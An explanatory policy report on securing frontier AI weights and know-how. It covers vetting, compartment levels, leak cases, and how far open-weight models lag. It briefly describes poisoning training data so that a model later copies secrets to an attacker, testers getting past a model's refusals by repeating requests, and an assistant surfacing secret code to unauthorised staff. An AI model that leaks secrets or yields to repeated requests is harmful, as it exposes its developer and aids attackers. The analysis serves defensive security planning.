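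Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June that the Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already have a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying AI abilities (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Many developers also have their own voluntary channels for sharing information with the US government.

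Companies hesitate to share more partly for legal reasons. Competitors that exchange sensitive information may break antitrust law, and technical details may fall under export controls. Companies may also worry that warnings they voluntarily give the government will become public. Meserole wants officials to state clearly what companies can share and when the government might have to release it. Doing so would cost little compared with most of the other proposals here.

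Proposals differ on whether to create new institutions. The 2026 priorities study calls for dedicated systems linking AI developers, other industries and government, whereas Meserole argues that strengthening existing channels would be quicker because participants already trust one another. The forum runs one of those channels and depends on industry support, so it has an interest in keeping the existing ones. Its members-only agreement leaves out smaller developers and the suppliers through which several of the 2026 intrusions took place.

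Companies also need help with staff vetting, because they cannot search a government's intelligence files. Government-supported vetting for people with access to sensitive AI systems ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness in the study. However, it would give officials influence over whom a private company can employ, and a researcher rejected because of a secret file might never learn why. A fair scheme would need a way to appeal, and would cover only the few jobs with direct access to weights or the systems that protect them.

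## How much time does security buy when know-how leaks and open models follow closely?

Vetting staff, isolating networks and hiring attack teams make sense only if they keep a model's abilities out of other hands for long enough to matter. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that they do, because rivals do their own research, employees change jobs and talk, and some companies publish open-weight models that can soon do much of what the guarded model can. If the sceptic is right, a developer with strong security delays everyone else by a few months, at great expense, and loses part of that lead because the precautions slow its own researchers.

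The strength of this objection depends on whether companies can keep their know-how secret and how far models anyone can download lag behind the best ones.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Better techniques can replace computing power. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction each year (2¹·⁵). Developers have also increased the computing power they use to train frontier models about fivefold each year.

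These rates give a rough idea of how much time stolen know-how could save. Together they amount to 14-fold growth a year (2.8 × 5). A rival growing at that pace gains a factor of 2.8 in a little under five months (ln 2.8 ÷ ln 14 ≈ 0.39 years). Stealing a year of the leader's new techniques would save the rival about five months, if it had discovered none of them itself and could use them all immediately. A single technique could be worth far more or less than the average.

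Know-how takes longer to put to use than stolen weights, but it can improve every later model its new owner trains. It is mainly useful to someone with chips, data and engineers, so a criminal group would probably have to sell a training recipe rather than use it. Techniques for improving a model after training are an exception, because they are cheap enough for a small team to apply to an open-weight model. Leaking them could make published models more dangerous.

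Know-how is also easier to take, because someone can explain a good idea in half an hour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for know-how, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six of them are new:

- drawing secrets out of an employee in friendly conversation
- getting secrets from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
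- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a place the attacker can reach

An attacker needs little to capture a conversation about how to train a model. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans did not find until 1952. In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a crisp packet, that vibrated with the sound. Either method could capture a conversation about training, though neither could be used to steal terabytes of weights.

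AI tools can also leak secrets inside a company. A programming assistant that can read all of the company's code may suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to open the file containing it.

The researchers consulted 20 experts, who thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, configuration mistakes and former employees. Only one of them was an expert in AI research, so the study is a better guide to the attacks than to how much the defences would slow AI researchers down.

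### Three leaks of know-how

In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. According to press accounts, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The public learned of the intrusion only in 2024.

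Linwei Ding used his access as a software engineer at Google to copy confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centres to a personal account. Prosecutors said he pasted text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Much of what he took concerned hardware, so only part of it counts as algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controls on copying and pasting to guard against insiders, and such controls might have made his method harder.

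Anthropic accidentally exposed its own internal information twice in March 2026, and blamed human error both times. It first left internal files open to the public, including drafts about Claude Mythos, which it had not yet announced. It then published source code for Claude Code, its programming agent. The code was for the software around the model and did not include the weights, but such software can make a model more capable without retraining, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count it among the insights worth protecting.

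Tighter protection of weights would have prevented none of these leaks. It is much less clear how much time the leaks saved anyone. Ding's conviction, for example, establishes that he took the files, but not that a competitor built anything better with them.

### How compartments would change a researcher's day

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing know-how into separate areas so that no single leak reveals everything. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, meant to stop the same five categories of attackers as RAND's levels for weights. A developer would use these measures alongside its protections for weights.

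To show what the levels mean in practice, they describe an imaginary researcher who chooses training data. She needs to know how the data mix affects another team's secret training recipe.

| Level | How she gets the answer | What an intruder with her access gets |
|---|---|---|
| **No compartments** | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel with dozens of members | The full recipe |
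| **ISL1** | She opens the other team's files on a secured company system | The full recipe and other teams' secrets |
| **ISL2** | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
| **ISL3** | A member of the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software records the transfer | The same, but requests to many teams would raise an alarm |
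| **ISL4** | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, but investigators could trace a leaked copy to her |
| **ISL5** | She asks through administrators, because she may not know who works on the recipe, and two people bring the summary on a disk | The same, with no network connection to the other team |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim that, at ISL4 and above, an attacker who controls all the servers in her compartment learns nothing about the recipe. That is slightly too strong, because the summary is on those servers. But she would need a separate operation to get the techniques.

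The higher levels would also restrict how researchers work and live. At ISL4, researchers could not use AI programming assistants that run on outside servers. The company would review their publications, restrict their foreign travel and require them to report relationships. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. At ISL5, they could not work on secret techniques remotely, and might have to live on or near the site. The company would admit only people cleared by a single country, which would exclude many of the industry's researchers.

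Compartments are particularly awkward for AI research because progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas. At ISL5, someone who works in one of the most sensitive compartments cannot have access to another, so a researcher who could have combined two techniques may never learn that the second one exists.

The experts mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be very costly, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice to each company, which can protect some insights more strongly than others. They also allow for a company guarding its weights at SL4 but its know-how only at ISL2. That looks like a sensible compromise for many developers, because a rival with stolen know-how still has to spend money and months training a model.

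### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its measure combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general ability.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

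That is a generous definition of catching up. When Edwards and Emberson instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. They also found an average gap of 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Both findings are reasons not to treat four months as a precise figure.

Hacking ability is more relevant to the immediate danger from a stolen model. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on multi-step simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview had sometimes completed, GLM-5.2 got about as far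 as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

| Measurement in 2026 | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, May** | General ability across many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter definition |
| **UK AISI, July** | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| **UK AISI, July** | Simulated attacks with many steps | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
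| **Epoch AI, October** | An index of hacking ability | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 |

UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. Epoch's October figure is longer, but the two organisations use different tests, so this does not necessarily mean the gap has widened again. UK AISI also considers its simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them.

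An average lag can also hide a large difference in ability at the top. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by CAISI and UK AISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

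A weaker model can still appeal to an attacker if it is cheap and lacks effective safeguards. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the Claude models. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

### How many months does a theft gain?

Suppose an open-weight model matches a new closed model four months after the closed one finishes training. Someone who steals the closed model on the day training ends can use it for four months before an equally good model is openly available. If the developer waits three months to release the model and the thief gets it only on release day, the thief's lead is one month.

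But Epoch AI and UK AISI measure the lag from the closed model's release to the open model's. If the open model arrives four months after the closed one is released, delaying the closed model's release also delays the open model.

| How long rivals take to catch up | Early use if stolen when training ends | Early use if stolen on release day, three months later |
|---|---|---|
| **Four months from the end of training** | 4 months | 1 month |
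| **Four months from release** | 7 months | 4 months |

The first row better fits rivals that catch up through their own research, because they do not have to wait for the release. The second fits rivals that depend on distillation or on ideas they can see in the finished product. In both cases, a thief gains most by stealing the model early.

The table covers only a single theft. A thief who keeps access to the developer's systems can take each new model as it appears and stay ahead of open-weight models for years. Security that keeps such a thief out prevents this lasting advantage, even though open-weight models catch up with each stolen model within a few months.

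### What a few months can achieve

A few months can be enough to repair a great deal of software against cyberattacks. UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before attackers have similar abilities without the same safeguards. Anthropic began giving Mythos to selected defenders in April 2026. A lag of four to seven months would have given them until sometime between August and November. But UK AISI warns that its results do not predict how quickly open models will match the large jump in ability that Mythos brought.

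A repair also has to reach users in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers find the flaw, and a few months of preparation achieve much less if updates arrive slowly.

A stolen model may also be further ahead than the measured lag suggests. Edwards and Emberson include only models with enough public test results, and they note that companies do not always release their best ones. If a developer has held back a much stronger model, which a thief would most want, the true lead could be well over four months.

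Governments and defenders can at least download a published model, measure what it can do and warn the people at risk, as UK AISI and CAISI have done. They cannot do this with a model that someone has stolen and is using in secret, and they may not know that they need to.

Some models may never have an open equivalent, because publishing weights is a choice. Alibaba and Meta have both published the weights of some models, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API. If companies stop publishing the models they consider most dangerous, the current lag will be a poor guide to how long those abilities would stay scarce, and stronger security would gain much more time.

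### What strong security costs

The most direct drawback of stricter security is slower research. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and stricter security slows its research by 10% but not the rival's. The developer loses 1.2 months of its lead each year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worth the delay only if it prevents at least one theft every three years or so (4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3). If compartments slowed research by a third, they would have to prevent a theft every year.

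These figures are invented, and they measure only the developer's competitive position. A theft that led to a catastrophe would be far worse than losing four months. Still, the calculation shows why the choice of security measures matters. Limits on copying weights affect fairly few people, whereas the top security levels for know-how affect almost every conversation between researchers.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to study the technology. People can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt them, and do safety research that requires access to the weights. Some of UK AISI's own research depends on such access. Sharing know-how can also make other companies' models safer. For example, training with human feedback made models more useful and better at doing what people wanted. If its inventors had kept it secret, rivals would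 have missed out on a safety technique as well as a commercial advantage.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as a criminal group can. Both have a point, since Hugging Face had skilled staff who could put an open model to work immediately, but many organisations that criminals attack lack such staff.

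Stronger security could also concentrate power. If only a few companies have the best models and nobody else can learn how those models work, the companies gain influence over everyone who depends on them. Restricting employees to compartments of information would also concentrate power inside each company, because only a few leaders would know everything the company could do. An employee who saw one part of a harmful project might not realise the project was harmful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards, which helps, but employees can report only what they have seen.

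Security could ease or intensify competition between developers. A company that trusts its security can use part of its lead for testing without worrying that a rival will steal the model in the meantime. But security doesn't give the company a reason to be cautious, and it may use the lead to pull further ahead instead. Rivals that cannot see how far behind they are may also assume the gap is large and cut corners to catch up.

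### Which dangers make a short delay worthwhile

The value of a delay depends on what people can do with it, and on who would use the model to cause harm.

| Danger | What a delay of several months allows | What happens once an open model catches up |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | Defenders can find and repair many flaws | More attackers have the ability, but fewer of the old flaws remain |
| **Biological weapons** | Governments can improve some controls, but probably cannot develop and distribute new vaccines | Many more people have the ability, and nobody can recall the model |
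| **Fraud and propaganda** | Companies can improve detection and warn the public | Cheap access for everyone probably matters more than the earlier theft |
| **Faster AI research** | The developer keeps the advantage to itself for longer | Rivals have the tool, but whoever had it first has already used it |

A short delay helps most clearly against cyberattacks, because every flaw repaired in the meantime reduces the harm that a later model can do. A few months of secrecy achieve less against biological weapons, unless governments use the time well. For this danger, decisions about publishing weights may matter more than protection against theft, because an open model could help thousands of people who lack the expertise that a state's weapons programme already has.

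AI research is different because an early advantage can grow. Suppose a stolen model doubles the speed of a rival's research, and the rival has enough chips to make full use of it. In four months, the rival makes eight months of progress. If an open model of the same quality then appears, other developers can work at the same speed, but the rival keeps its four extra months of progress.
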